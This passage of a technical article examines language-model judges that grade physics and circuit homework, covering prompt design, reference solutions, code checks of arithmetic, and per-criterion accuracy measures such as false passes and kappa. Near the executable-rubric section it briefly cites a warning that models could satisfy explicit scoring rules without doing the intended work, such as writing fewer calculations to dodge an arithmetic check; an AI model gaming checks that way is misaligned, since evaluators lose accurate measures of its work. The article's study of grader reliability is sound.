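quote:     P = 2IR = 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 mW
formula:   P = 2IR
test:      2 × 3 × 4 = 24; reference: (3 mA)² × 4 kΩ = 36 mW
verdict:   not met
```

The "test" field matters most here, because the numbers at 12 V give the judge no reason to object.

A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so its verdict can draw on the quotation only if the verdict field comes after it. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two models judge one criterion at a time, with and without writing a rationale before the verdict. The rationale raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, by 6.7 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 8.4 for Qwen2.5-32B. The criteria were about following instructions, such as those on format or tone. Models that reason before answering may gain less from a written rationale.

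Written reasons do not guarantee accuracy, however. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two specialised classifiers that return only probabilities. On college chemistry answers, the classifiers agreed with the teaching assistants' marks in 81.0% and 80.3% of cases, and the language models in 76.1% to 79.2%. The classifiers also cost far less. But a teacher who doubts one of their verdicts has no quotation to check, which is a serious drawback for homework feedback.

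In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the same researchers describe a grading framework they built, which requires a reason for every verdict and lets the judge answer "cannot assess". They also tested whether giving the judge marked examples improves its accuracy. Five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. In a test on chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered the accuracy of two judges by 0.6 and 2.7 points and raised that of a third by 2.1. Examples are worth including, but the gain is small enough that it needs checking for each judge. The framework also balances the verdicts among the examples so that the judge isn't biased towards passing answers.

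A schema can enforce the judge's output format. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, gives its judges a schema that specifies the exact fields to return, which eliminates parsing failures. For the method prompt, a schema could limit the verdict to the three permitted values, but the verdict could still be wrong.

### Completeness

GPT-4o misjudged completeness in 31 of the 283 solutions in the first Georgia Tech study. Chen and colleagues give two examples of complete solutions that it wrongly flagged because it judged how thorough they were. One student had calculated the voltages and powers that the problem asked for, but GPT-4o called the solution incomplete because it did not discuss the direction of the current. Another had found the required current and voltage, but GPT-4o criticized the solution for missing explanations between the steps.

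Narrowing the judge's task makes this mistake less likely. The rubric lists the quantities that the problem asks for, the judge copies the student's result for each one or writes "none", and a program marks completeness from those entries. For answer E, the judge would return "2 mA" for part (a) and "none" for part (b). If a part asks for an explanation or a sketch, the judge still has to decide whether the student has provided one, so the rubric should describe the minimum that counts.

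### One prompt for all criteria or one for each

In the first Georgia Tech study, GPT-4o answered the questions about all five criteria in one response. This costs little, and the judge can assign a fault to arithmetic rather than method. The main risks, both of which appeared in Kortemeyer and colleagues' exam study, are that one overall impression can influence every score and that the judge can overlook items on a long list.

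Separate prompts avoid both problems, but each one has to repeat the problem, the reference solution and the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models judge the same material both ways. Judging one criterion at a time took 5,003 requests instead of 1,021, but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Pan and colleagues found a clear advantage for separate prompts:

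| Balanced accuracy, with rationale | Whole list at once | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.9% | 77.4% |

However, the real advantage of separate prompts is probably smaller than the 7 to 12 points in the table, because the way they built the test favours separate prompts. They had four models judge whole lists at once and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, so the test consists of cases where judging whole lists had already given inconsistent results. The labels came largely from the same four models judging the disputed criteria individually, with two stronger models settling the rest. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160.

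Pathak, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for programming exams in *Rubric Is All You Need*. They graded 80 Java submissions against a 35-mark rubric, first with the whole rubric in one prompt and then with a separate prompt for each point. With the whole rubric, the correlation with the human marks was 0.912 and the average score was too high by 8% of the maximum. With separate prompts, the correlation fell to 0.742 and the average score was too low by 33% of the maximum, or about 11.5 marks.

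Pathak and colleagues explain that a judge considering only one point tends to give zero unless the code fully meets it, whereas the human graders were fairly lenient. Strictness that affected all submissions equally would not have lowered the correlation, so the judge must have been much harsher on some students than on others. A teacher couldn't correct that by adding the same number of marks to every score.

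In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, which covered essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, using separate prompts or a shared one made no difference to the main conclusions, so separate prompts can't be assumed to be more accurate. A separate prompt is still a reasonable default for method, because the judge needs room for a definition, examples and a test of the formula. The judge should see the whole answer and know what the other criteria cover, so that it doesn't fail a solution for a missing unit. Completeness and arithmetic can share a prompt if the judge only has to copy results and calculations. Before using separate prompts, a teacher should compare the average score with human marks on a sample, which would reveal a shift as large as the one in the Java study.

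### The Georgia Tech follow-up

Chen and colleagues made three changes to improve GPT-4o's grading of circuit homework:

- **Separate steps.** GPT-4o judged completeness, method and units in separate steps, and the final answer and arithmetic together in another. It then summarised the results for the student.
- **Problem data.** The first study had supplied the reference solution and the final answers, but not the problem or the circuit diagram. The new prompts added short descriptions of both, the quantities to find and the intended method, such as node voltage analysis.
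- **Hints.** Each step included warnings about errors that GPT-4o had made before, such as rejecting equivalent fractions or treating rounding as a calculation error.

They tested the new prompts on 87 student solutions, 39 on basic circuit variables and elements and 48 on circuits of resistors. A response counted as correct only if GPT-4o judged every criterion correctly. The number of correct responses rose from 65 to 85, or from 74.71% to 97.70%.

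That is a large gain, but Chen and colleagues tested the three changes only together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The hints may account for most of it. If so, a teacher could keep the single prompt and avoid the extra requests.

The hints also make the result hard to generalise. Chen and colleagues wrote them from errors in the first study, and the 87 solutions come from the same course collection. The paper doesn't mention setting any solutions aside for testing. Some hints contain specific cases, such as the statement that 26.4 cents equals 0.264 dollars. If that student's solution was among the 87, GPT-4o's prompt already contained the answer to the difficulty. The 97.70% therefore shows how well the prompts handle known errors, and the rate could be lower for a new class with new problems.

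The two topics were also among the easier ones. In the first study, GPT-4o was right 96.0% and 89.5% of the time on them, averaged over the criteria, compared with 77.9% on alternating-current circuits.

Chen and colleagues also reran 13 of the earlier misjudgments and counted 11 as corrected. They were generous in at least one case, in which a student had written −16/6 Ω for −8/3 Ω. GPT-4o no longer called the answer incorrect, but it still advised double-checking the division.

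One of the hints would cause a new error. GPT-4o had criticised a student for finding a resistance by a valid but less common route, so the prompt for method now includes "If the final answer is correct, assume the method used was valid." A judge that follows this instruction has to pass answer D on method. It would be safer to ask whether each equation is true for the circuit, because that allows unusual methods but not 2IR.

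### How a reference solution helps and misleads

Without a reference solution, the judge has to solve the problem itself, and it may accept a wrong answer that looks right. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, measured this on 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three human markers had scored them. Five newer models then marked each answer without a solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. The table gives the average difference between the mean of the five models' marks and the human mark, as a share of the marks available:

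| What the judges received | Average error |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 0.127 |
| Correct solution as well | 0.083 |
| False solution as well | 0.316 |

The individual human markers differed from their own majority verdict by 0.051 on average.

Providing the correct solution reduced the error only on flawed answers. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the error was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it. On the other answers, the error inferred from these figures fell from about 0.19 to 0.08.

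The clearest disagreements with the human markers follow the same pattern. A correct solution helps the models catch wrong numbers, but it can also make them more likely to reject a right answer in a different form. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. In one, GPT-3.5 had calculated the force on the bottom of a swimming pool without including atmospheric pressure, and its result was too small by a factor of almost seven. With the correct solution, only two such cases remained, but the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Typical cases involved estimates with a range of acceptable values, unusual wording, or small differences in rounding, such as 9.361 yards where the textbook has 9.4.

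The researchers had a model create the false solutions by changing the correct answer, for instance doubling it, reversing its sign or shifting the decimal point. The judges largely followed these solutions, and their error was more than twice what it was with no solution. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error (0.216) and Grok 4.1 the highest (0.384).

The prompt must have contributed to this. It instructed the models to compare the answer with the solution and to be strict, but it allowed them to return only a number, so they had no space to write down a check of the physics. A prompt that requires a quotation and a test might make a judge less deferential, but the study did not include one.

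*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, by Yeadon and colleagues, addresses the method criterion more directly. Eight models checked the 237 solutions to difficult physics questions for errors, with and without the correct final answer. The prompt that included the answer also warned that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. With that prompt, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. The models detected errors 30 percentage points more often in solutions with a wrong answer, but 8 points less often in the 24 solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning (95% confidence interval from 20 points less to 3 points more). So there is no evidence that giving a judge the correct answer helps it catch answers like D.

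The researchers then repeated the test on seven of the models with false reference answers. When the reference answer was a solution's own wrong result, the models flagged the solution 66 points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no answer. When a sound solution came with a false reference answer, the models flagged it 58 points more often. In 83% of these new false alarms, they placed the error in a correct step in the middle of the working. A judge that names a faulty line may therefore be reacting only to a mismatch between the final answer and the reference answer, so a person should check the line before a student loses marks for it.

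The researchers reviewed 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or not physical. Someone should therefore solve each problem independently before grading starts. If several otherwise good answers fail at the same point, the reference solution is the first thing to check.

For the method criterion, it may also help to remove the numerical results from the reference solution and leave only the equations. The reference would still show which approach works, but the judge could not compare the final answer against it. None of these studies tested this, but it targets the cue that misled the models, and a program can check the final answer separately.

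If no reference solution is available, disagreement between several judges can show which scores a person should check. In Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues' study, the 20% of questions on which the five models disagreed most accounted for 59% of the total error. Disagreement was a much weaker sign of error on longer university exam questions, and it can't reveal errors that all the judges share, such as the swimming pool error.

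### Checking arithmetic in code

A judge can make arithmetic errors while looking for them. A student in the Georgia Tech course correctly calculated

9 × (1/35) / (1/10 + 1/35) = 2

and GPT-4o responded that the expression does not equal 2. It then offered a "correct method", which also gave 2. One line of code would have settled the matter. Pathak and colleagues divided the work in this way for the Java exam, with a compiler to find syntax errors and a program to add up the marks.

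The same division works for a calculation:

1. The model copies every line in which the student calculates something and separates the expression from the stated result, without correcting anything.
2. A program confirms that each copied line appears in the student's answer. Otherwise the model might turn 12 / 6 = 3 into 12 / 6 = 2 and hide the error.
3. The program evaluates the expression and rounds it to as many digits as the student gave.
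4. The program checks that every number in the expression comes from the problem, an earlier result or a list of known constants.
5. The model looks only at lines that fail one of these checks, and decides whether the cause is a slip, a rounding difference or a transcription error.

The first and last lines in this table come from answers B and D. The other two come from the version of the problem with a 10 V source, where the current is 1.67 mA.

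| Student's line | Program's result | What the checks find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 6 = 3 | 2 | Wrong result | Slip |
| 1.67² × 4 = 11.11 | 11.16 | Wrong result | Rounding difference: the unrounded current gives 11.11 |
| 1.76² × 4 = 12.39 | 12.39 | 1.76 has no source | Transcription error: the student miscopied 1.67 |
| 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 | 16 | Nothing | None |

The second student probably kept the full value of the current in a calculator and wrote down a rounded one, so marking this as an arithmetic error would be unfair. The calculation in the third line is correct, which shows why step 4 is necessary. D's line passes, and the formula is judged under the method criterion.

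The program should keep the units when it evaluates an expression. It will then detect the lost prefix in answer C and can pass that line to the units check.

Algebra can be checked the same way. One student's formula for the output voltage of an amplifier circuit was equivalent to the reference, but GPT-4o stopped simplifying halfway and marked it wrong. It still failed on this formula after Chen and colleagues improved the prompts. A computer algebra program could subtract one formula from the other and check whether the difference is zero.

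This procedure applies an executable rubric to a single criterion. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, applied the idea to whole rubrics. They had language models translate written criteria into Python functions, which then scored responses without a judge. The task was to pick the better of two texts:

| Share of correct choices | HealthBench (medical answers) | ArgQuality (arguments) | HelpSteer (assistant replies) |
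|---|---|---|---|
| Written rubric, Qwen3-30B as judge | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Best executable rubric | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The fastest set of functions took about 0.009 seconds per evaluation, compared with 1.7 seconds for the written rubric. The accuracy figures look better than they are because the middle row shows the best of nine versions for each dataset. On the medical answers, even the best version was barely better than chance. Code can count words or search for a warning phrase, but it can't easily determine whether medical advice is sound. Code is much better suited to checking arithmetic, which only requires evaluating the expression, but Dhole and colleagues did not test calculations.

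In their study, some of the checking code written by a model had faults. One function set a maximum score of 20, although its components added up to 19. Some functions called text-analysis tools but made no real use of them. Before using such code, a teacher should run it on calculations with known errors, including all the lines in the table above.

Dhole and colleagues warn that models could also learn to satisfy explicit scoring rules without doing what the rules are meant to reward. A solver could avoid errors in the arithmetic check by writing fewer calculations. The program should therefore report how many lines it checked, and record arithmetic as "not observed" if it found no lines to check.

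## Testing the grader on each criterion

Only a comparison with expert marks shows whether a judge applies each criterion correctly, even when the prompts are carefully written. Many studies report this comparison as a single number, such as the correlation between total scores. That number can be high even if the judge is often wrong about particular criteria.

In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade 520 handwritten submissions from two stages of the Indian Physics Olympiad and a university course in quantum mechanics. In the second of two grading rounds, its total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.93 to 0.96. Its top five candidates in the final selection were the five the examiners had chosen for the national team. But when the examiners had given partial credit for part of a question, GPT-5.5 gave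 exactly the same number of points only 32.8% of the time.

Errors in opposite directions cancel when the points are added. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) gives the example of a question part with four one-point criteria. If a teaching assistant credits two of them and the model credits the other two, both award 2 points but disagree on every criterion. In Kortemeyer's study, GPT-6 Astra made 95 yes-or-no decisions about each of 252 thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich. The paper compares these decisions with the teaching assistants' marks only for parts, problems and whole exams. A full comparison by criterion was impossible because the assistants had sometimes entered one mark for several rubric steps. Experts who mark a test sample should therefore record every criterion separately.

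### The procedure

1. Set aside answers that nobody used when writing the rubric, the prompts or the examples.
2. Have two experts mark every criterion independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Record how often they agree, then settle the differences.
3. Count the answers that fail each criterion. If there are fewer than about 30, add more.
4. Run the judge on the same kind of input that it will receive later, such as scanned handwriting.
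5. For each criterion, count the false passes, where the judge accepts work that fails the criterion, and the false fails, where it rejects work that meets it.
6. Report false passes as a share of the failing answers and false fails as a share of the answers that meet the criterion, with a confidence interval for each.

Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues revised their instructions after studying the disagreements in round one, then regraded the same submissions, without the fresh sample that step 1 calls for. Exact agreement on the 7,058 question parts rose from 63% to 70%, but they advise confirming the gain on an untouched exam.

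Agreement between experts shows how much agreement to expect from a judge. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, two reviewers and a model judge applied the same yes-or-no criteria to 200 items. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of the items, and the judge agreed with them on 89.5% and 87.0%. So part of the judge's shortfall comes from criteria that people also read differently. In one such case from Xu and colleagues' Olympiad benchmark, the judge and the expert both accepted the final answer but disagreed about how much explanation an entropy calculation needed, which the rubric should specify.

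Other models can't replace the experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made model judges agree more with one another, but not with people. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) treats the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct, so its error rates measure only how often a judge disagrees with that majority.

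Step 3 uses 30 failures because a judge that misses one failure in ten still has a 35% chance of catching all of 10 failures (0.9¹⁰), but only a 4% chance of catching all of 30. If failures are rare, a researcher can take more answers from weaker students or models. A sample of mostly correct work also makes every grader look good, because graders differ mainly on flawed work. Donaldson and colleagues found almost no grading error on perfect physics solutions and a wide spread on imperfect ones.

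Finding false passes requires a deliberate search. Students who lose points unfairly will complain, but *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that they rarely complain about points they didn't earn. A teacher who relies on appeals will therefore see mostly false fails.

### How a high base rate flatters a grader

The base rate is the share of answers in the test set that meet a criterion. Suppose 200 students solve a problem and 190 of them, or 95%, use a sound method. One grader marks every method "sound" without reading anything. Another reads the work and correctly judges 90% of the sound methods and 90% of the unsound ones.

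| | Always says "sound" | Reads the work |
|---|---|---|
| Sound methods accepted | 190 of 190 | 171 of 190 |
| Unsound methods caught | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts | **95%** | **90%** |
| False fails | 0% | 10% |
| False passes | 100% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% |

The useless grader has a higher share of correct verdicts, but the two error rates and balanced accuracy both reveal the problem. A study that reports only the share of correct verdicts should at least print the score of a grader that always gives the most common answer. On one set of assistant replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that always giving the same score matched the human labels more often than any of five model judges did.

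The grader that reads the work marks 28 solutions as unsound, but 19 of those are sound. It fails 10% of sound solutions, and because so few solutions are really unsound, these errors make up about two thirds of its "unsound" verdicts. A teacher should check each of these verdicts before a student sees it.

The two rates also allow a researcher to correct a pass rate. The careful grader accepts 172 of the 200 solutions, or 86%, although 95% are sound. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity (the share of good work it accepts) and specificity (the share of bad work it catches) from a sample that people have also marked, and uses them to remove the bias:

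corrected share = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.86 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.95, the true share. For the grader that marks every answer "sound", the denominator is zero, since its verdicts contain no information about the answers. The correction also fails if the rates are different for new answers, as they may be if the grader is more lenient with one model's fluent solutions than with another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to state whether they measured the rates separately for each model, on how many answers, and with what confidence interval.

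### Kappa and weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa is the usual way to allow for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the grader gave the same number of each verdict but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The grader that reads the work marks it "sound" 86% of the time, and the experts do so 95% of the time. By chance, both would mark it "sound" in 0.95 × 0.86 = 81.7% of cases and "unsound" in 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7%. The expected chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.824, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) = 0.43. Kappa for the grader that always marks the work "sound" is exactly 0.

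Kappa identifies the useless grader, but it still depends on the base rate. If only half the methods were sound, the careful grader would have the same two error rates and the same 90% of correct verdicts, but its kappa would be 0.80. A judge with a kappa of 0.43 for method and 0.80 for units could therefore be equally good at both. Similarly, in *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about scientific computing problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human raters in 87.5% of 80 cases on one yes-or-no measure and in 85.0% on another, but the kappas were 0.66 and 0.22. Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports exact agreement of 78.6% and a kappa of −0.11 on a criterion where almost all ratings fell into one category.

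*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which stay high when one verdict dominates. Both are poor at detecting a grader that approves everything. PABAK for yes-or-no verdicts is 2p_o − 1, so the grader that always returns "sound" would score 0.90 on PABAK and about 0.95 on AC1. No single coefficient replaces the counts of false passes and false fails.

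If a criterion has more than two levels, ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. Weighted kappa makes larger disagreements cost more:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average penalty for the observed disagreements, and D_e is the average penalty if the verdicts were paired at random. On a scale from 0 to 2, linear weights give a penalty of 1 for a difference of one level and 2 for a difference of two levels. Quadratic weights give penalties of 1 and 4.

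Suppose experts score 100 answers and give 30 zeros, 40 ones and 30 twos. Two graders each give the same totals as the experts and match them on 80 answers. On the remaining 20, the first grader is always off by one level, while the second gives 0 instead of 2 or 2 instead of 0.

| | Off by one level | Confuses 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.70 | 0.70 |
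| Kappa, linear weights | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The weights change the result so much that readers need to know which ones a study used. They also make sense only if the levels are in order. "Not observed" does not lie between "met" and "not met", so it needs a separate count. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had a similar problem with a scale whose ends stood for opposite failures, "below target" and "above target".

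Pooling the criteria brings back the base-rate problem. Suppose that, of 100 solutions, 95 have a sound method and 40 have correct units. A grader that always passes the method and always fails the units has a kappa of 0 on each criterion. Pooling all 200 verdicts raises kappa to 0.55, because the grader's verdicts match the difference in pass rates between method and units. The drug discovery study found this effect in its human raters. Their pooled weighted kappa of 0.59 was higher than the average for the separate criteria, and the study concludes that agreement should be read one criterion at a time.

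### The Georgia Tech results

The homework benchmark by Chen and colleagues is an early example of reporting results separately for each criterion. Its three models are long out of date, but the pattern in their scores still shows the effect a base rate can have.

The 283 student solutions were in typed form. The researchers had converted the handwriting with a scanning tool and corrected the result by hand, so the models did not have to read it. Each model wrote free-form feedback on the five criteria, and a human rater classified its assessment of each criterion as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The published percentages count only the fully correct ones:

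| Criterion | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 48.04% | 89.05% | 92.93% |
| Method | 74.91% | 95.75% | 98.23% |
| Final answer | 47.35% | 84.10% | 84.10% |
| Arithmetic | 35.34% | 83.39% | 78.09% |
| Units | 52.65% | 90.46% | 72.07% |
| Average | 51.66% | 88.55% | 85.08% |

The averages for GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, are 3.5 points apart, but the gap is much larger on units, where Llama was 18 points behind. Llama was slightly ahead on completeness and method. Its lowest scores on units were in the three topics with time-varying signals, where its units were correct 54% to 59% of the time.

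Chen and colleagues attribute this to leniency. Llama tended to approve students' work, so it had more false passes, while GPT-4o was stricter and had more false fails. Most students finished the problem and used a sound method, so Llama's leniency caused few errors on those criteria. It caused many more on units because many students left them out.

Leniency alone could produce such a gap, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, a grader wrongly rejects 1% of good work and wrongly accepts 60% of bad work. If 97% of students use a sound method, its grades for method will be right 97% of the time. If only 55% use units correctly, its grades for units will be right 72% of the time. These figures are close to Llama's, although the grader's error rates are the same on both criteria.

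The published tables don't include how many students met each criterion, so the real numbers might be different. Without those counts, readers can't calculate the false passes and false fails, or the score of a grader that marks every criterion as met. The 98.23% on method could therefore come from a model that reads the work closely or from one that approves nearly everything.

Another limit is that the study had only one rater, the paper's first author, who had also graded the students' homework as a teaching assistant. He knew the solutions well, but no second person checked how he classified the feedback.

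Counting partly correct verdicts as wrong also affects the comparison. In one of these verdicts, the student's method was right and the model said so, but then it called one step unclear. For GPT-4o and Llama, the verdicts across all six topics add up as follows:

| Criterion | GPT-4o: correct / partly / incorrect | Llama 3 70B: correct / partly / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 252 / 20 / 11 | 263 / 9 / 11 |
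| Method | 271 / 9 / 3 | 278 / 4 / 1 |
| Final answer | 238 / 28 / 17 | 238 / 34 / 11 |
| Arithmetic | 236 / 30 / 17 | 221 / 43 / 19 |
| Units | 256 / 18 / 9 | 204 / 53 / 26 |

If partly correct verdicts counted as right, the gap on units would shrink from 18 points to 6 (96.8% and 90.8%), and Llama would be ahead on the final answer. Counting them as wrong is defensible, because partly wrong feedback may well mislead a student, but this rule accounts for much of the difference between the models.

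Some topics have too few solutions for firm conclusions. Operational amplifiers and frequency response have 28 each. On completeness for operational amplifiers, Llama got 26 right, or 92.86% (95% confidence interval about 77% to 98%), and GPT-4o got 22 right (about 60% to 90%). The intervals overlap, so the difference of four solutions doesn't establish which model is better on this topic. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because many solutions came from the same students.

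### GPT-5.1 and a graduate grader

Sun and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, on 513 of the solutions in EDU-CIRCUIT-HW, written by 11 students. The model graded typed transcriptions of the work, and the researchers compared its reports with experts' reports at three levels. Binary agreement means both found at least one error or both found none. Type agreement requires the same error codes, such as "equation" and "unit". Point agreement also requires the same deduction for each code. For comparison, the table includes results from a graduate teaching assistant who graded the handwriting directly.

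| Grader | Transcription by | Any error | Error types | Exact points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate assistant | none | 83.63% | 82.46% | 81.29% |
| GPT-5.1 | Experts | 89.47% | 78.36% | 74.46% |
| GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.91% | 78.17% | 74.27% |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 77.78% | 65.50% | 61.99% |
| GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.58% | 63.16% | 59.84% |
| Always "no error" | none | 72.12% | 72.12% | 72.12% |

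The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from the base rate. Of the 513 solutions, 72.12% were correct, and a grader that never deducts anything agrees with the experts on all the correct ones at every level. With expert transcriptions, GPT-5.1 beat that grader by 17 percentage points on whether an error existed, but by only 2 on the exact points. When it worked from its own transcriptions, it did worse than that grader on both error types and points.

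GPT-5.1 was better than the assistant at noticing errors but much worse at classifying them. Its percentages correspond to binary agreement with the experts on 459 solutions and type agreement on 402. In the other 57 of those 459 solutions, GPT-5.1 and the experts both found an error but chose different codes. Only 143 solutions contained an error, and both must have found one in at least 89 of them. GPT-5.1 therefore chose a different code from the experts in between 40% and 64% of the solutions where both found an error. The assistant did so in only 6 solutions, or at most about 10%.

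This matters more for feedback than for grades, because a student told to practise arithmetic instead of circuit equations will work on the wrong thing. Some of the confusion may come from overlap between the equation and method codes. The assistant knew the course and probably shared the experts' habits when the codes overlapped. The three levels of agreement don't show which of the five codes causes the confusion, and a reader would need the false passes and false fails for each code to find out.

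### How misread handwriting enters the scores

The difference between 74.46% and 61.99% on exact points is entirely due to transcription, since the grader and the solutions were the same. GPT-5.1 made at least one error in 71.54% of its transcriptions and Gemini 3 Pro in 37.62%. Most of these errors didn't change the grade because they concerned something the rubric didn't cover. Between 7.6% and 19.6% did, depending on which model transcribed the work.

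A reading error can show up under any criterion. If the model reads µF as mF, the student seems to have used the wrong unit. If it reads 15 as 5, the student seems to have miscopied a value or calculated wrongly. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the model misplaced a fraction bar and turned 1 + R₆/R₄ into (1 + R₆)/R₄, which looks like a wrong equation. Misread symbols like these affected the grade about 20% of the time, and misread diagrams usually affected it less than 10% of the time.

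According to Sun and colleagues, most of the harmful transcription errors led to undeserved deductions. They therefore added a check, which they tested on 821 solutions by other students. Wherever GPT-5.1 had deducted points, it searched the transcription for likely misreadings and then regraded the solution. Doubtful cases went to a teaching assistant. For transcriptions made by GPT-5.1, point agreement rose from 66.87% to 75.76%, and the teaching assistant had to grade only 4.4% of the solutions.

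This repair can't find misreadings that help the student, because it skips solutions that lost no marks. *DiploMat* (2026) tested whether vision models copy handwritten arithmetic as written, and found that they changed digits in false equations towards the correct result more often than their ordinary misreadings would explain. They almost never did this with typed copies of the same equations. A program that checks the arithmetic can't catch such a correction, because it has only the transcription to check.

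A test of the grader should include solutions in which an expert has checked the original page and confirmed that a digit is wrong there. Running the grader on both expert transcriptions and the scans, as Sun and colleagues did, separates reading errors from errors of judgment.

### The judge in TPS-CalcBench

Zheng and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Pro, on all eight of their criteria for heat-shield calculations. A domain expert scored 62 model answers from 0 to 2 on each criterion, and the researchers calculated the weighted kappa and the average difference between the judge's scores and the expert's:

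| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Judge minus expert |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter identification | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Unit consistency | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Formula selection | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| Presentation clarity | 0.76 | +0.04 |
| Result interpretation | 0.74 | +0.09 |
| Assumption justification | 0.72 | +0.06 |
| Calculation accuracy | 0.71 | +0.08 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.68 | +0.11 |

Calculation accuracy oddly comes second to last, below presentation clarity, even though whether a calculation is right should be less a matter of opinion than whether it is clearly presented. The judge was also slightly lenient on it, with a difference of +0.08, or about five points too many across the 62 answers. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the judge rewards well-organised answers regardless of their content. A program could check much of the calculation accuracy, but not physical plausibility, where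 the judge was most lenient and errors are most dangerous.

The order of the criteria is uncertain, however. *SCICONVBENCH* reports a kappa of 0.64 with a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.83, based on 80 cases. The intervals for 62 answers are probably wide too, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.80 could be chance. The table of kappas doesn't specify the weights. Only one expert scored the answers, so the results don't show whether two engineers would agree on plausibility any better than the judge and this expert did.

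The average differences also obscure some large errors. On 7 of the 62 answers, the judge and the expert were two levels apart on at least one criterion, meaning one marked a complete failure where the other marked no fault. A third reviewer settled these cases. The judge's ranking of the six models was closer to the expert's, with a correlation of 0.94. Since there were no ties, the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models.

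### Tests from late 2026

The newest tests of physics grading are much larger, but they report results by question part or type of question instead of by criterion. The best evidence on false passes comes from Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, who sorted the 7,058 parts by the examiners' score. In round two, GPT-5.5 gave some credit to 20% of the parts that the examiners had given zero, and took points off 13% of those they had given full marks.

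The recurring disagreements the researchers list seem to involve the method criterion. GPT-5.5 sometimes gave credit for plausible symbols or diagrams, and overvalued a correct final answer when the reasoning had serious errors, as in answer D. One rubric offered half a point for the "correct shape" of a thermodynamic cycle on a graph, and the model often awarded it to curves that bent the wrong way, even though it had the correct graph. When the researchers wrote out which lines had to be vertical and how the others had to curve, the model stopped making this mistake in the cases they had identified.

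In round one, GPT-5.5's scores were too high by an average of 13.3% of the available points for conceptual explanations and 4.7% for numerical questions. In round two, these averages fell to 4.3% and 0.7%.

In Kortemeyer's study, GPT-6 Astra's totals followed the assistants' closely, with an R² of 0.94, up from 0.46 for the 2024 system. The rubric and the input had also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the model. The totals were on average nearly 2 points too high, out of 69.5. On a numerical question worth 5.5 points, R² was only 0.74, and the errors depended on the quality of the work. According to the fitted line, a student given 0 points by the assistants would get 1.1 from the model, and one given full marks would get 5.4. A grader with many false passes and few false fails would produce this pattern, but confirming that explanation would require comparing the 95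 separate decisions.

Both studies also had the model flag work that a person should review. Excluding the flagged parts raised R² to 0.98 in Kortemeyer's study, but left only 62.8% of the decisions to the model. In the final Olympiad selection, GPT-5.5 was confident about 1,724 of 1,898 question parts and did not flag them. Its scores for 87 of these (5%) still differed from the official scores by more than a point. A teacher who reviews only flagged work would miss those errors, so a random sample of the unflagged work needs checking too.

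## Reading a solver's scores criterion by criterion

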